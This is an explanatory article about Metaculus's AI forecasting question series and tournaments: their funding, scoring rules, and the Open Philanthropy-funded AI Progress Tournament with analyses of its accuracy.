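# AI question series, tournaments and funder partnerships on Metaculus

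## How does Metaculus ask and score questions about AI, and who pays for them?

Metaculus is a website where people publish probabilities for future events and receive scores once the outcomes are known. It combines users' probabilities directly, whereas in a prediction market traders buy and sell shares in an outcome. Artificial intelligence is one of its largest subjects. Users forecast the exam results of language models, the revenue of AI laboratories, the smuggling of chips and the loss of office jobs. By mid-2026, about 1,900 people had answered its question on when the first general AI system will appear.

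Outside organisations support much of this activity. Philanthropic funders have paid for tournaments and the site, research institutes and a journalist have worked with Metaculus on questions, and AI companies have donated the use of their models.

### From draft to resolution

One completed question is lbiii's *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024). GPT-5 was the expected next large language model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The question belonged to a question series, a set of questions on one theme, usually without prizes. A tournament has a common ranking of forecasters and usually a prize pool.

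Any logged-in user can propose a question, though Metaculus staff write many of them. Volunteer moderators review each proposal, typically within a week or two, and send back the ones that need work. Most of the work is on the resolution criteria, the rules for deciding how the question turned out. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which is whether a genuine clairvoyant could say definitely if the event happened. One example that struggles to pass is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?", because it is unclear what counts as a goal.

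The usual remedy is to replace the large question with several small ones that someone can check. Metaculus did this in its first AI series, announced in *When will AI arrive?* (2017). The series opened with 16 questions on topics such as self-driving trucks, poker, speech transcription and the video game StarCraft 2. For the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, Metaculus relied on the Loebner Prize, an existing chatbot contest.

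The criteria for AI questions can be quite legalistic. For a set of questions on the best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models covering many academic subjects, Metaculus adopted the wording of Hypermind, another forecasting site. A model was ineligible if its developers had trained it specifically on the exam's data. The model did not have to be publicly released, but its score had to appear in a published paper or be announced through a laboratory's official channel, and a particular leaderboard would settle doubtful cases. These rules help prevent foreseeable disputes, such as those over memorised answers or rumours of secret models.

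Metaculus also rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it considers them important enough. This favours questions about already published figures, such as benchmark scores, over ones that need investigation.

The GPT-5 question opened on March 28, 2024. Metaculus strongly discourages changes to a question's text after it opens, because people have already forecast on it. The GPT-5 question was continuous, so each user spread probability over a range of possible dates. A binary question takes a single probability of yes, which Metaculus limits to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025), a binary question on nearly the same event, drew 393 forecasters, compared with 113 for the question about dates.

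Metaculus computes the community prediction as a median of individual forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. It hides this figure for a while after a question opens so that early forecasts do not influence later ones. Until November 2024, the site also maintained the Metaculus Prediction, a separate proprietary forecast that gave more weight to users with better records. On questions that resolved in 2021, it was only slightly more accurate, with a Brier score (a measure of squared error, where lower is better) of 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the community prediction.

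Users can revise their forecasts until the closing date, here January 1, 2026, or until the event happens. GPT-5 came out on August 7, 2025. The last community prediction Metaculus recorded had a median of August 12, with half of the probability between August 3 and September 3. The five-day error measures only the final forecast, which followed more than 16 months of revision.

Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question, and for the few it considers most important, Metaculus names a person or panel in advance to decide. Metaculus does not score questions that it resolves as "ambiguous", meaning that nobody can establish what happened, or "annulled", meaning that the facts are clear but the question failed, for example because it rested on a false assumption. (Before April 2023 "ambiguous" covered both.) Both are a constant risk for questions about AI because the field changes so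 fast. Lawrence (2023) asked when a Chinese developer would beat the MMLU score of GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model; 64 people forecast, and Metaculus annulled the question two and a half years later. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) covers several years, and it resolved No for 2024 and Yes for 2025 but was annulled for 2026. Any count of how accurate the site has been on AI leaves such questions out.

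### How the scores work

All Metaculus scores derive from the log score. For a binary question, this is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% probability that GPT-5 will be announced in 2025. If it is announced that year, the score is ln 0.8, or about −0.22. Otherwise the score is ln 0.2, or about −1.61, because the forecaster gave that outcome only 20%. The best possible score is zero. Metaculus does not accept a probability of zero for an outcome, because the score would be minus infinity if that outcome occurred.

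The log score is "proper", meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with the baseline score, which rescales the log score so that a know-nothing forecast (50% on a binary question, a flat distribution on a continuous one) earns 0 and a perfect binary forecast earns 100. A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance and says so earns 68 points if it happens and loses 132 if it does not, for an expected score of 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132, or 28. Forecasting 70% instead lowers the expected score to 24, and forecasting 90% lowers it to 21. Forecasting 99% lowers it to −34, because the forecaster earns 31 more points than with the honest forecast if the event happens but loses 432 more if it does not.

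On a continuous question, any exact date has a probability of zero, so Metaculus instead takes the logarithm of the probability density, which measures how concentrated the forecaster's probability was around the true answer. For example, if a question's range covers ten months and the whole range counts as one unit, a forecaster who considers all dates equally likely has a density of 1 everywhere and scores ln 1 = 0. A second forecaster puts half of their probability on August, which is a tenth of the range. Their density there is 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5, so they score ln 5, about 1.61, if the event happens in August. They spread the other half evenly over the remaining nine months, which gives a density of about 0.56, so they score about −0.59 if the event happens in any of those months.

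If the answer falls outside the range, Metaculus scores the probability the forecaster gave to that outcome, as it would on a binary question. The final community prediction gave GPT-5 a 5.5% chance of being released after January 1, 2026. If OpenAI had released it that late, the forecast's log score would have been ln 0.055, or −2.9.

The peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, again rescaled, so all the peer scores on a question add up to zero. Metaculus switched to baseline and peer scores in November 2023. Older AI projects used the previous points system, which mixed the two ideas.

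Both scores are averages over the whole scheduled life of a question. The time before a user's first forecast counts as zero, and so does any time between an early resolution and the planned closing date. The second rule keeps forecasters from gaming the system, though it can seem unfair to people who were right. For example, a question about whether something will happen by 2030 can end early only with a yes, so without the rule a forecaster could gain by stating a very high probability at the start and lowering it later.

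The GPT-5 question, for example, resolved 147 days before its scheduled close, so almost a quarter of its planned duration counted as zero for everyone. The community prediction finished with a peer score of 47.0, well above the typical forecaster's, but its baseline score was only 11.6, slightly below the average of 13 for all scores on continuous questions up to November 2023.

In an older question about the board game Go, Metaculus' *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015), the community prediction ended at 90% and the answer was yes. Yet its baseline score was −4.4, a little worse than a constant 50% forecast would have scored, so it must have been below 50% for part of the time. Because a final forecast and a score can give different impressions of the same crowd, a claim about accuracy has to specify which one it uses.

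### Where the money comes from and what it buys

The most direct funding arrangement is a contract for a particular tournament, under which the sponsor receives forecasts on a subject it chooses. In July 2019, according to Good Ventures' *Metaculus — AI Forecasting Tournament*, the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a $100,000 contract for work on forecasting the future of machine learning. Carl Shulman, an adviser who was not on its full-time staff, had proposed the contract. Metaculus now sells this as a service: the client describes a problem, Metaculus breaks it down into questions, and the client receives a synthesis of the forecasts and the reasoning behind them.

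The public record of these deals is probably incomplete. Open Philanthropy said that it does not usually publish pages about contractor agreements and had made an exception for this one.

A general grant does not pay for any particular forecast. Open Philanthropy recommended $5.5 million for the Metaculus platform and its services, and Metaculus remained free to decide which questions to run. Open Philanthropy expected the grant to provide better planning tools for itself, its grantees and many others, and gave extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens as examples of where they would help. It classified this kind of funding separately, listing its grants for platform development under "Forecasting" and an award for forecasting tournaments under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI".

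Prize money goes to the forecasters. Under rules that Metaculus introduced in March 2024, each participant's share of the pool is proportional to the square of their summed peer scores, so someone with a total of 100 earns four times as much as someone with 50, and anyone with a negative total earns nothing. Sponsors get the forecasters' work and sometimes hire them. Bridgewater, a hedge fund, uses an annual contest with a $25,000 pool to find talent, and has hired some of the top competitors. The prize pool is a poor measure of a project's cost, since somebody also has to write and resolve the questions. Some support is not in cash. *Launching the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series Q3* (2024) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic donated credits for the use of their models in a series of tournaments between AI forecasters, which had $30,000 in prizes per quarter.

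Some partners bring subject knowledge and an audience. The GPT-5 question came from a partnership with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee. *Forecast in the Understanding AI Series With Timothy B. Lee* (christian, 2024), which announced the partnership, describes a collaboration on questions "inspired by Lee's writing on AI" and mentions no payment in either direction. Such partners get testable versions of questions they already care about, and a crowd to answer them. Research institutes can benefit in the same way. *Metaculus launches round 2 of the Chinese AI Chips Tournament*, for example, asks forecasters to support the research of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Words like "collaboration" and "support" do not show whether anyone paid, so it is safer to call a partnership unpaid only where one of the parties has confirmed it.

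Paid private projects are the least publicly documented. A client can hire Pro Forecasters, people with strong records whom Metaculus pays to work on selected projects. Metaculus promises the client the forecasters' probabilities and written reasons. Several of the Pros that Metaculus profiles list AI among their subjects. A client can also rent a private copy of the site, billed monthly or yearly, where the client's own staff make the forecasts. Metaculus' *Work With Us* also lists custom evaluations of language models and private tournaments between forecasting bots.

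Outsiders cannot check forecasts that stay private, but commissioned forecasts can be made public. When the Pros forecast respiratory disease for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency received monthly reports and the public could also read the forecasts.

### Dated outline

Most of the dates from 2022 onwards come from the announcements on the EA Forum's *Metaculus* page and from the news page of Metaculus.

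- 2016: first resolved AI question, on Go
- January 2017: AI Milestones question series
- 2019: Open Philanthropy's commission for forecasts of AI progress, the origin of what Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, later assessed
- November 2021: first fortified essays (essays that argue from quantified forecasts), and afterwards Metaculus' *AI Progress Essay Contest*
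- October 2022: recruitment for a team dedicated to AI forecasting
- May 2023: report on the AI Pathways workshop with the Future of Life Institute
- December 2023: Chinese AI Chips Tournament
- March 2024: Future of AI, AI Benchmarks and Understanding AI series
- July 2024: AI Forecasting Benchmark Series, for bots
- February 2025: Threshold 2030 forecasts on AI and the economy
- June to August 2025: AI 2027 questions, AI Diffusion Index and AI Pathways Tournament
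- 2026: FutureEval bot tournaments and the Labor Hub

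## How was the Open Philanthropy-funded AI Progress Tournament designed?

Open Philanthropy's $100,000 contract of July 2019 led to a public contest, the Forecasting AI Progress Tournament, 17 months later. Entrants predicted AI test scores, computing power, numbers of research papers and economic figures over periods from six months to about ten years. The best forecasters and essayists shared $50,000. Metaculus wanted data about forecasting as much as the forecasts themselves, which explains several unusual rules.

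### An earlier site for AI questions

Carl Shulman, who recommended the contract, had to be independent of Metaculus because Open Philanthropy forbids its outside advisers from recommending organisations they have ties to.

Metaculus was working on a separate AI project before the contract, though the contract may have paid for some of the later work. In the Long-Term Future Fund's grant report *April 2019* (2019), a grantmaker mentioned that Metaculus was helping Ben Goldhaber and a colleague set up a private version of its site for questions about AI. The AI site had its own subdomain, and its questions did not appear on the main site. Prieto dates the series to late 2019 and early 2020, but some of the questions must be older, since one was about the largest amount of computing power used in any published AI training run by mid-2019.

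The forecasters were a small group of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) found about 90 questions on the subdomain in addition to those in the main site's AI category. A quarter of the way through its life, the median subdomain question had 12 predictions, compared with 39 on the main site.

The group was small enough to discuss a question in depth. Several forecasters held an online workshop on a question about whether, at some point before 2024, the compute used in the largest AI experiments would go two years without doubling. They first clarified the wording, establishing for example that an experiment's date meant its first public announcement, not the end of training. Then they compared rough estimates, spent half an hour writing out arguments in a shared document, and revised their probabilities. The site's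 question writers later pointed out a weakness in a version of this question. A forecaster could do fairly well by counting how often laboratories run very large experiments, without learning anything about the chips and budgets behind the trend.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity concerned with threats to humanity's survival, also funded work related to Metaculus by Lagerros and Goldhaber. Their *Technical AI Forecasting Dictionary* describes standard definitions for question writers, which they worked on with the site's users.

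The site's biggest practical problem was getting questions resolved. The person who wrote many of the overdue questions told Dillon that they would resolve up to 40 of them within weeks, but 18 months later they had not. By mid-2023 Prieto could find only 34 resolved questions from the series, 23 binary and 11 continuous.

### The public contest and its parallel on Hypermind

Metaculus opened the new tournament to everyone in December 2020. It published several start and end dates, most of which seem to mark different stages of the project. The official start was December 9, but the first questions opened on December 14. Forecasting was to end in mid-April 2021. In its rules, Metaculus gave the tournament's approximate end as June 2021, when the first round's main questions came due. The official end date, May 1, 2023, comes shortly after the last questions that counted for prizes.

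Open Philanthropy also paid Hypermind, the forecasting company whose wording Metaculus borrowed for its MMLU questions, to run a parallel contest. Good Ventures' *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* lists a $121,124 contract awarded in March 2021. Luke Muehlhauser was Open Philanthropy's investigator for the grant. The two published contracts total $221,124.

Hypermind's contest was already running by the March award date, since it lasted from February 16 to April 9, 2021, according to ActuIA's *Hypermind launches major forecasting competition on AI progress to 2023*. The award date therefore probably marks an administrative step rather than the start of the work. Metaculus had also named Hypermind in its rules as a platform running the same questions, which suggests that the two companies had planned the parallel run earlier.

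Hypermind asked 26 questions about progress up to 2023 and offered about $7,000 in prizes. The dates and number of questions fit the last of Metaculus's three rounds, so Hypermind's contest probably copied that round rather than the whole tournament. Metaculus barred its entrants from taking part on Hypermind. It gave no reason, but the ban kept the two crowds separate, which would make comparing them more informative.

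### What the organisers wanted

*Launching the Forecasting AI Progress Tournament* describes the tournament as a "proof of concept" for putting probabilities on important questions about the future of AI. The organisers planned to collect a very large number of forecasts over many time frames, develop the best way of combining them, and use the results to map AI's future. They also promised in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* to make the results public.

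This plan needed many questions with clear numerical answers, some of which had to resolve soon, because a model that learns to combine forecasts has to be trained on forecasts whose accuracy is known. The organisers also wanted to measure how accuracy declines over longer forecasting periods, so they needed the same people to forecast both the near and the distant future.

### Three rounds and four subjects

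Metaculus divided the questions into three rounds, named after ideas in statistics and machine learning rather than the subjects of the questions. Each round covered a period that began when the round opened and lasted six months for the Maximum Likelihood Round, 12 months for the Hill Climbing Round and 24 months for the Deep Learning Round. Entrants had two months to forecast in each round.

The first round ran from mid-December 2020 to mid-February 2021, and the second from mid-January to mid-March. The organisers listed the third round as mid-January to mid-April in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress discussion*, but it probably opened in mid-February, because that would fit the two-month limit and the round's questions about research papers start counting on February 14.

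Metaculus planned about 30 questions per round, or 90 altogether, but Prieto later counted 111. The extra questions seem to come from the first round, for which Metaculus lists 51. If the other two rounds had 30 each, the total would be 111. Some of the 51 were long-range questions, so "about 30" may have meant only the questions that counted for prizes.

Prieto sorts the questions into four categories. The largest was benchmarks, standard tests that researchers use to compare AI systems. For example, Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on image classification on ImageNet be* (2020) asked for the highest percentage of photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, that any model would label correctly with its first guess by June 14, 2021. Metaculus resolved the question a day after that date, whereas the earlier site had long delays.

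In one question, forecasters predicted the largest amount of compute used to train an AI system by January 14, 2022, measured in petaFLOPS-days. A petaFLOPS-day is a quadrillion arithmetic operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The earlier workshop covered a similar subject, but forecasters now had to give a distribution over amounts, which can distinguish a small increase from a very large one in a way that a yes-or-no question about doubling cannot.

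The third category was research output. Metaculus asked, for example, how many papers on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) would appear on the preprint server arXiv between December 14, 2020 and June 14, 2021. The economic questions covered topics such as the share prices of technology companies and technology's weight in the stock market. In the last round, for example, Metaculus asked what the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be on February 14, 2023.

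Prieto found that 69 questions had resolved by June 2023, of which 32 were about benchmarks, 17 about papers, and 10 each about compute and the economy. All had numeric answers. Forecasters could extend trends from past figures, and Metaculus could look up the answers.

This convenience made the questions less relevant, and Prieto doubts that some of the measures reveal much about AI. For example, the tournament included several questions about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. The number of papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on a field's growth. Some forecasters who commented in the first round also complained that the questions were neither very informative nor very interesting. Open Philanthropy used the same four categories to describe its contract with Hypermind, so they were at least acceptable to the funder.

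Metaculus repeated many of the questions with later dates. It asked about ImageNet again in the second round, for January 14, 2022. The first round included questions on the number of reinforcement learning papers up to June 2021 and up to the start of 2031. Repeating questions allowed the organisers to compare forecasts of the same quantity over several periods, and so to separate the effect of a longer horizon from that of a harder subject.

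The tournament had a six-member advisory board. Three members worked at OpenAI: Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Carroll Wainwright, who was also a co-founder of Metaculus. Owain Evans worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre where Brundage was an affiliate. The other two were Joscha Bach of the AI Foundation and Saurabh Mishra, who managed Stanford's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics about AI.

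The board clearly knew the subject, but half of its members came from one laboratory, whose models could set some of the records that entrants were forecasting. The board members' titles do not show how much influence they had on the questions.

### How Metaculus divided the $50,000

The prizes for forecasting came to $43,500. Each of the three rounds had its own prize, and a fourth, the Bayes Prize, rewarded performance across all of them. The remaining $6,500 went to the Dreyfus Prize for essays about the long-term future of AI, which people could enter without forecasting. Metaculus paid the top five in each category.

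| Prize | Basis | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Likelihood | 6-month round | $2,200 | $1,500 | $1,300 | $1,100 | $900 | $7,000 |
| Hill Climbing | 12-month round | $3,000 | $2,000 | $1,750 | $1,250 | $1,000 | $9,000 |
| Deep Learning | 24-month round | $2,500 | $1,750 | $1,300 | $1,050 | $900 | $7,500 |
| Bayes | All three rounds | $7,500 | $5,000 | $3,500 | $2,500 | $1,500 | $20,000 |
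| Dreyfus | Essays | $2,250 | $1,750 | $1,250 | $750 | $500 | $6,500 |

Someone who came first in every forecasting category would have won $15,200, almost half of it from the Bayes Prize. The 24-month round paid less than the 12-month round, even though its winners waited a year longer. The Bayes Prize partly made up for this by giving people a reason to stay for all three rounds.

To be eligible for a round's prize, an entrant had to make at least one forecast on every question in that round. The Bayes Prize required at least one on every question in the tournament. At ten minutes a question, 111 questions would take more than 18 hours, not counting updates. In the second and third rounds, entrants also had to leave at least three comments, which gave Metaculus some written discussion alongside the forecasts. If a question turned out to be ambiguous, Metaculus dropped it from the entry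 requirement.

Requiring participants to answer every question gave the organisers more complete data. It also made scores easier to compare, because people couldn't answer only the questions they expected to do well on. But it put specialists at a disadvantage. A computer vision researcher might have had excellent forecasts for ImageNet and no interest in Alphabet's share price, but would have had to answer both to win anything.

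Participation fell as the tournament went on, though there is no way to tell how much the rule contributed. The first ImageNet question had 74 forecasters and the second had 48. The resolved questions from the last round each had between 26 and 39.

### Why a top-five prize can reward exaggeration

Metaculus told entrants that reporting their true beliefs would give them the highest expected score. The tournament used the older points system, which, like the current scores, rewarded forecasting early and updating when news arrived.

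The advice about honesty holds for the average score, but the prizes depended on rank, and only the top five entrants won money. An entrant who would probably finish lower therefore had little to lose by taking risks.

As a simplified example, suppose a round has 30 questions scored with the plain log score, and a forecaster believes each answer has a 60% chance of falling in the upper half of the permitted range. If they forecast this honestly, they put a probability of 0.6 on half of the range, which is a density of 1.2. They score ln 1.2, or 0.182, when the answer falls in the upper half, and ln 0.8, or −0.223, when it does not. Their expected total over the 30 questions is about 0.6.

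If they instead claim 75% without believing it, they score ln 1.5, or 0.405, when the answer falls in the upper half and ln 0.5, or −0.693, when it does not. Exaggerating lowers their expected total by 1.6 points, to about −1.0.

But suppose that it takes a total of 3 to finish fifth and win $900. With honest forecasts, the forecaster needs at least 24 of the 30 answers to fall in the upper half:

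24 × 0.182 − 6 × 0.223 ≈ 3.0

If their beliefs are accurate and the questions are independent, the chance of this is 1.7%. With the exaggerated forecasts, 22 answers are enough:

22 × 0.405 − 8 × 0.693 ≈ 3.4

The chance of that is 9.4%. Counting only the fifth prize, exaggeration raises the expected winnings from about $15 to about $85. The gain is limited, because if the forecaster claimed 90%, each miss would lower their score so much that they would need 24 answers again.

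The tournament's questions were correlated. A single new technique could raise the records on several image benchmarks at once, so an entrant could bet on fast progress on all the questions and do either very well or very badly. The incentive to take this risk also depended on an entrant's position, since someone with a comfortable lead had reason to be cautious.

This may not have done much damage to the combined forecasts. The community prediction is a median, so exaggerations in opposite directions tend to cancel out, and many Metaculus users care about their long-term record as well as the money. Exaggerations in the same direction would still have shifted the median. The 2024 payout rule, based on squared scores, removes the sudden drop in prize money after fifth place, though squaring still rewards risk-taking to some extent.

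### Long-range forecasts without a prize

The tournament's out-of-sample questions were those that would resolve only after Metaculus had paid the prizes. Entrants had to answer them to be eligible, but their answers did not affect the rankings, so Metaculus offered no reward for accuracy on these questions. It told entrants that the questions "might be the most important to answer" for understanding the future of AI.

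The cut-off date was not entirely clear. The organisers wrote in their FAQ that anything running beyond about mid-February 2022 would not count. Taken literally, this would have excluded the main questions of the 24-month round, which came due in February 2023 and had their own $7,500 prize. Either the organisers meant 2023 or they changed the plan.

At most, about 42 of the 111 questions were out-of-sample, since Prieto found that the other 69 had resolved by June 2023. A competitor for the Bayes Prize might have had to answer dozens of questions that could not help them win, such as one on the number of reinforcement learning papers by 2031. The sensible way to maximise winnings was to guess quickly on these and spend the time saved on the scored questions.

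Metaculus offered other reasons to try. It promised to keep tracking accuracy on the long-range questions, so forecasters could eventually see how well they had done. Essayists competing for the Dreyfus Prize would also use the forecasts as material. These reasons might have been enough for users who cared about their record or the subject.

The organisers had no easy alternative. Holding back part of the money until 2031 would have made it worth much less to most people, and somebody would have had to administer it. Paying for the long-range answers immediately would have rewarded participation rather than accuracy, which nobody could yet judge. Making those answers compulsory at least gave Metaculus forecasts for the distant dates from the same people who answered the short-range questions, and it could use their early results to judge how far to trust their long-range forecasts.

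## How accurate were the tournament's forecasts?

The tournament's forecasts beat a know-nothing guess, but by less than Metaculus's continuous forecasts usually do. Forecasters underestimated how well AI systems would score on benchmarks and overestimated how fast compute and the number of research papers would grow. These findings come from Prieto's analysis of the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023. Prieto scored the Metaculus Prediction, the site's proprietary forecast, as it stood when each question closed.

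### What the scores amount to

The tournament's forecasts had a mean log score of 0.701 and a median of 0.868. Spreading probability evenly over a question's range would have scored zero. The average for all resolved continuous questions on Metaculus was 2.17, so the tournament's forecasts scored below the site's average despite the prize money. Prieto suggests that the questions may have been harder or may have attracted fewer or less careful forecasts.

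Converting these scores into probabilities requires the base of the logarithm, which Prieto does not give. Either base 2 or the natural logarithm is possible, because Metaculus (2022) switched its tournament leaderboards from the first to the second in April 2022, between the tournament and the analysis. One question suggests base 2. It asked what percentage of the performance of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers would be in the United States in November 2022. The answer was 43.74%, and the forecast put about 3.3% of its probability on each percentage point around that value. It scored 1.41. With the natural logarithm, that score means the forecast's density was 4.1 times that of a uniform forecast, so the question's range would have been about 120 percentage points wide, which makes no sense for a share. With base 2, the density was 2.7 times uniform and the range was about 80 points,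 which is plausible.

With base 2, a mean of 0.701 means that the forecasts typically put 2^0.701, or about 1.6 times, as much probability density on the true answer as a uniform guess. The site-wide average corresponds to about 4.5 times. (Natural logarithms would give 2.0 and 8.8.)

A few questions have a large effect on the mean. The two worst scores, −8.07 and −5.67, came from questions about how much performance graphics cards would offer per dollar, where the forecasts were wrong because card prices rose sharply after the pandemic. Without those two questions, the mean would be 0.93. Four benchmark questions scored above 5 because the forecasts concentrated a lot of probability at the right answer. Two of these were about the old video game Montezuma's Revenge, and their answers were the lowest value the question allowed. The other 28 benchmark questions averaged 0.04, practically the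 same as a uniform guess.

About 70% of the forecasts had a positive score. Peter Mühlbacher, a research scientist at Metaculus, cautioned that this was not a near-failure, because even a perfect forecaster does not beat a uniform guess every time. For example, someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice gives more than the uniform 1 in 11 only to totals from 5 to 9, which come up two-thirds of the time. Mühlbacher also thought the comparison with the site average was a bit unfair. Many tournament questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus, so forecasters had to predict further ahead.

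Prieto found no sign that accuracy fell as the gap between closing and resolution grew from four months to two years, but the data were too imprecise to detect a moderate decline. The effect's 95% confidence interval ran from −0.002 to 0.002 points per day. Over a year, that allows a change of up to 0.73 points in either direction, which is more than the mean score.

The number of forecasters on a question had no measurable effect on accuracy either. Each question had about 25 to 100 forecasters, and Prieto thinks a crowd of 25 may already provide most of the benefit of averaging.

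### How Prieto tested for bias

The bias test starts by finding where the true value fell in the forecast distribution. On the first ImageNet question, for example, the median forecast was that the best model would label 86.53% of the photographs correctly. The answer was 86.78%, which fell at the 83rd percentile because the forecast had given an 83% chance to a result that low or lower.

On some questions, a lower number means faster progress. Prieto reversed the scale for these, so that a high position always means progress was faster than expected. For example, perplexity is lower when a language model predicts text better. In January 2022, the median forecast for perplexity on the WikiText-103 benchmark was 15.71, and the answer was 14.80. The forecast gave a 12% chance of a result that low, so the position becomes 88%.

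If forecasts are unbiased and their spread is about right, the positions should fall evenly between 0% and 100%, with as many in the bottom tenth as in any other. Prieto checked this with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed spread and an even one. For all 69 questions together, the test found no significant bias. Averaging Prieto's figures by subject gives a different picture:

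| Subject | Resolved questions | Average position of the answer | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 63% | 0.79 |
| Compute | 10 | 24% | −0.60 |
| Research papers | 17 | 23% | 1.00 |
| Economy | 10 | 37% | 1.21 |

If the forecasts were unbiased, the average position would be close to 50%. Forecasters underestimated benchmark progress and overestimated compute and paper counts, and these errors roughly cancelled out in the pooled test. They may also have overestimated the economic measures, but the evidence was too weak to rule out chance.

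Many of the benchmark misses were small in absolute terms. The median forecast for ImageNet in January 2022 was 86.9% and the answer was 88.3%, but the forecast distribution was so narrow that the answer fell near its upper edge. The error was larger for the number of natural language processing papers posted in 2021. Forecasters expected about 9,600, and the total was about 8,100. Prieto attributes this error to forecasters expecting exponential growth to continue. They still scored better on average on papers than on benchmarks, because their distributions for papers were wide enough to put some probability on the lower numbers.

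Prieto's notes on individual questions suggest that the benchmark bias arose because forecasters moved their predictions towards the existing record as weeks passed without a new one, and became too sure that it would stand. On the COCO object detection test, they expected almost no change by June 2021. A paper beat the record about a month after the question closed, and the improvement was ordinary compared with those of earlier years.

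### Reasons to doubt the pattern

Prieto tentatively suggests that AI advances surprisingly fast on well-defined tests, while its effects on the world and the attention it receives lag behind. Prieto is cautious about this interpretation because some of the measures may be weak evidence about AI, and because most of the forecasts came due before or just after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Conditions have changed a lot since then.

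The graphics-card questions also explain much of the compute result. Prieto blames two temporary factors, disrupted supply chains and demand from cryptocurrency miners. The 2022 fall in technology shares similarly caused two of the economic misses. Forecasts that were too optimistic tended to miss by a wide margin, with the answer more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th.

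The questions were also not independent. The 32 benchmark questions covered only 13 measures, most of them at two or three dates, so one unexpected advance could count several times. Prieto's significance tests counted each question as separate evidence, which probably makes the difference between subjects look more certain than it is. In a later discussion, Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had really underestimated benchmark progress, but expected forecasters to have learned from it.

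Accuracy also depended on which forecast was used. The Metaculus Prediction makes the crowd's view more extreme, which helps when the crowd is too cautious. On continuous AI questions, the crowd was often already overconfident, and according to Metaculus, the simpler community prediction had the better log score.

### The small expert group did better, on easier terms

Prieto also scored the small group's forecasts on 34 questions from the earlier AI site. On continuous questions, their mean log score was 1.766. In base 2, that is equivalent to giving the correct answer about 3.4 times the density a uniform forecast would, compared with 1.6 times in the tournament. On binary questions, their mean score was 0.246, equivalent to giving every correct outcome about 59% if a 50% forecast scores zero.

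Only 11 of these questions were continuous, and the two groups answered different questions, so the results don't establish that a few experts beat a larger crowd with prizes. Short deadlines may have helped. The median horizon was only 77 days for the binary AI questions that Dillon studied, which came from both the main site and the AI site. Prieto found no bias in the expert group's forecasts and very weak evidence that they were too cautious on binary questions.

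### Did Metaculus do better than chance on AI?

Dillon's July 2021 analysis had suggested the opposite of Prieto's benchmark result. It covered 64 resolved questions (41 binary, 16 numeric and 7 about dates). Dillon used the community prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life, so that forecasters would not get credit for noticing answers that were already obvious.

On the binary questions, the median forecasts implied that about 17 developments would happen, and 11 did. If the probabilities were right and the questions were independent, the chance of a result that low was about 2.5%. The independence assumption is doubtful because a slow year for AI would affect many questions at once. Dillon called the evidence of excessive optimism weak.

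The forecasts on numerical questions were overconfident instead. Half of the answers were on the faster side and half on the slower, but only 2 of the 16 fell within the middle half of the forecast, where about 8 should have been.

Dillon and Prieto can both be right, since they studied different kinds of questions. Dillon found that a question about whether a particular development will happen by a deadline can resolve negatively because nobody tried it, or because a laboratory did it but never submitted the paper that the criteria required. On a benchmark question, a new record by anyone counts, and forecasters who expect the old record to stand can err only by underestimating progress.

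In March 2023, Grilo wrote in *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* that the community's forecasts on AI performed "close to randomly". Their Brier score, averaged over each question's life, was 0.237, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time and 0.126 for the community's forecasts on all subjects. Forecasts made six months or more before resolution did no better than chance, though this finding rests on at most 21 questions.

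Grilo also looked for question features associated with poor accuracy. For AI questions, the only statistically significant feature was that the forecast moved more than good updating would produce. With 17 features and 33 questions, one such result could easily be due to chance.

Metaculus replied to Grilo in May 2023 with an analysis of 152 AI questions, 64 binary and 88 continuous. Grilo had used the score for the site's "Artificial intelligence" category alone, while Metaculus pooled four overlapping categories. With the pooled questions, the community's Brier score improved to 0.207, and the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.182.

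Metaculus argued that whether a Brier score of 0.207 is good depends on the questions. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 60% chance can expect a score of 0.24, because the outcome is close to a toss-up. In a simulation that assumed the community's probabilities were exactly right, the community still scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time. Metaculus has an obvious interest in the answer, but Grilo came round to a similar view. *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*, a follow-up, reported that the community scored 0.210 on AI questions, compared with 0.248 for a simple guess from past frequencies. The AI forecasts clearly contained some information, but they were much less accurate than the community's forecasts across all subjects, which scored 0.127.

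Metaculus scored continuous questions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the average of the Brier scores a forecast would get for predicting whether the answer will be at or below each possible value. The community scored 0.096, a 44% improvement on the 0.172 for a uniform guess.

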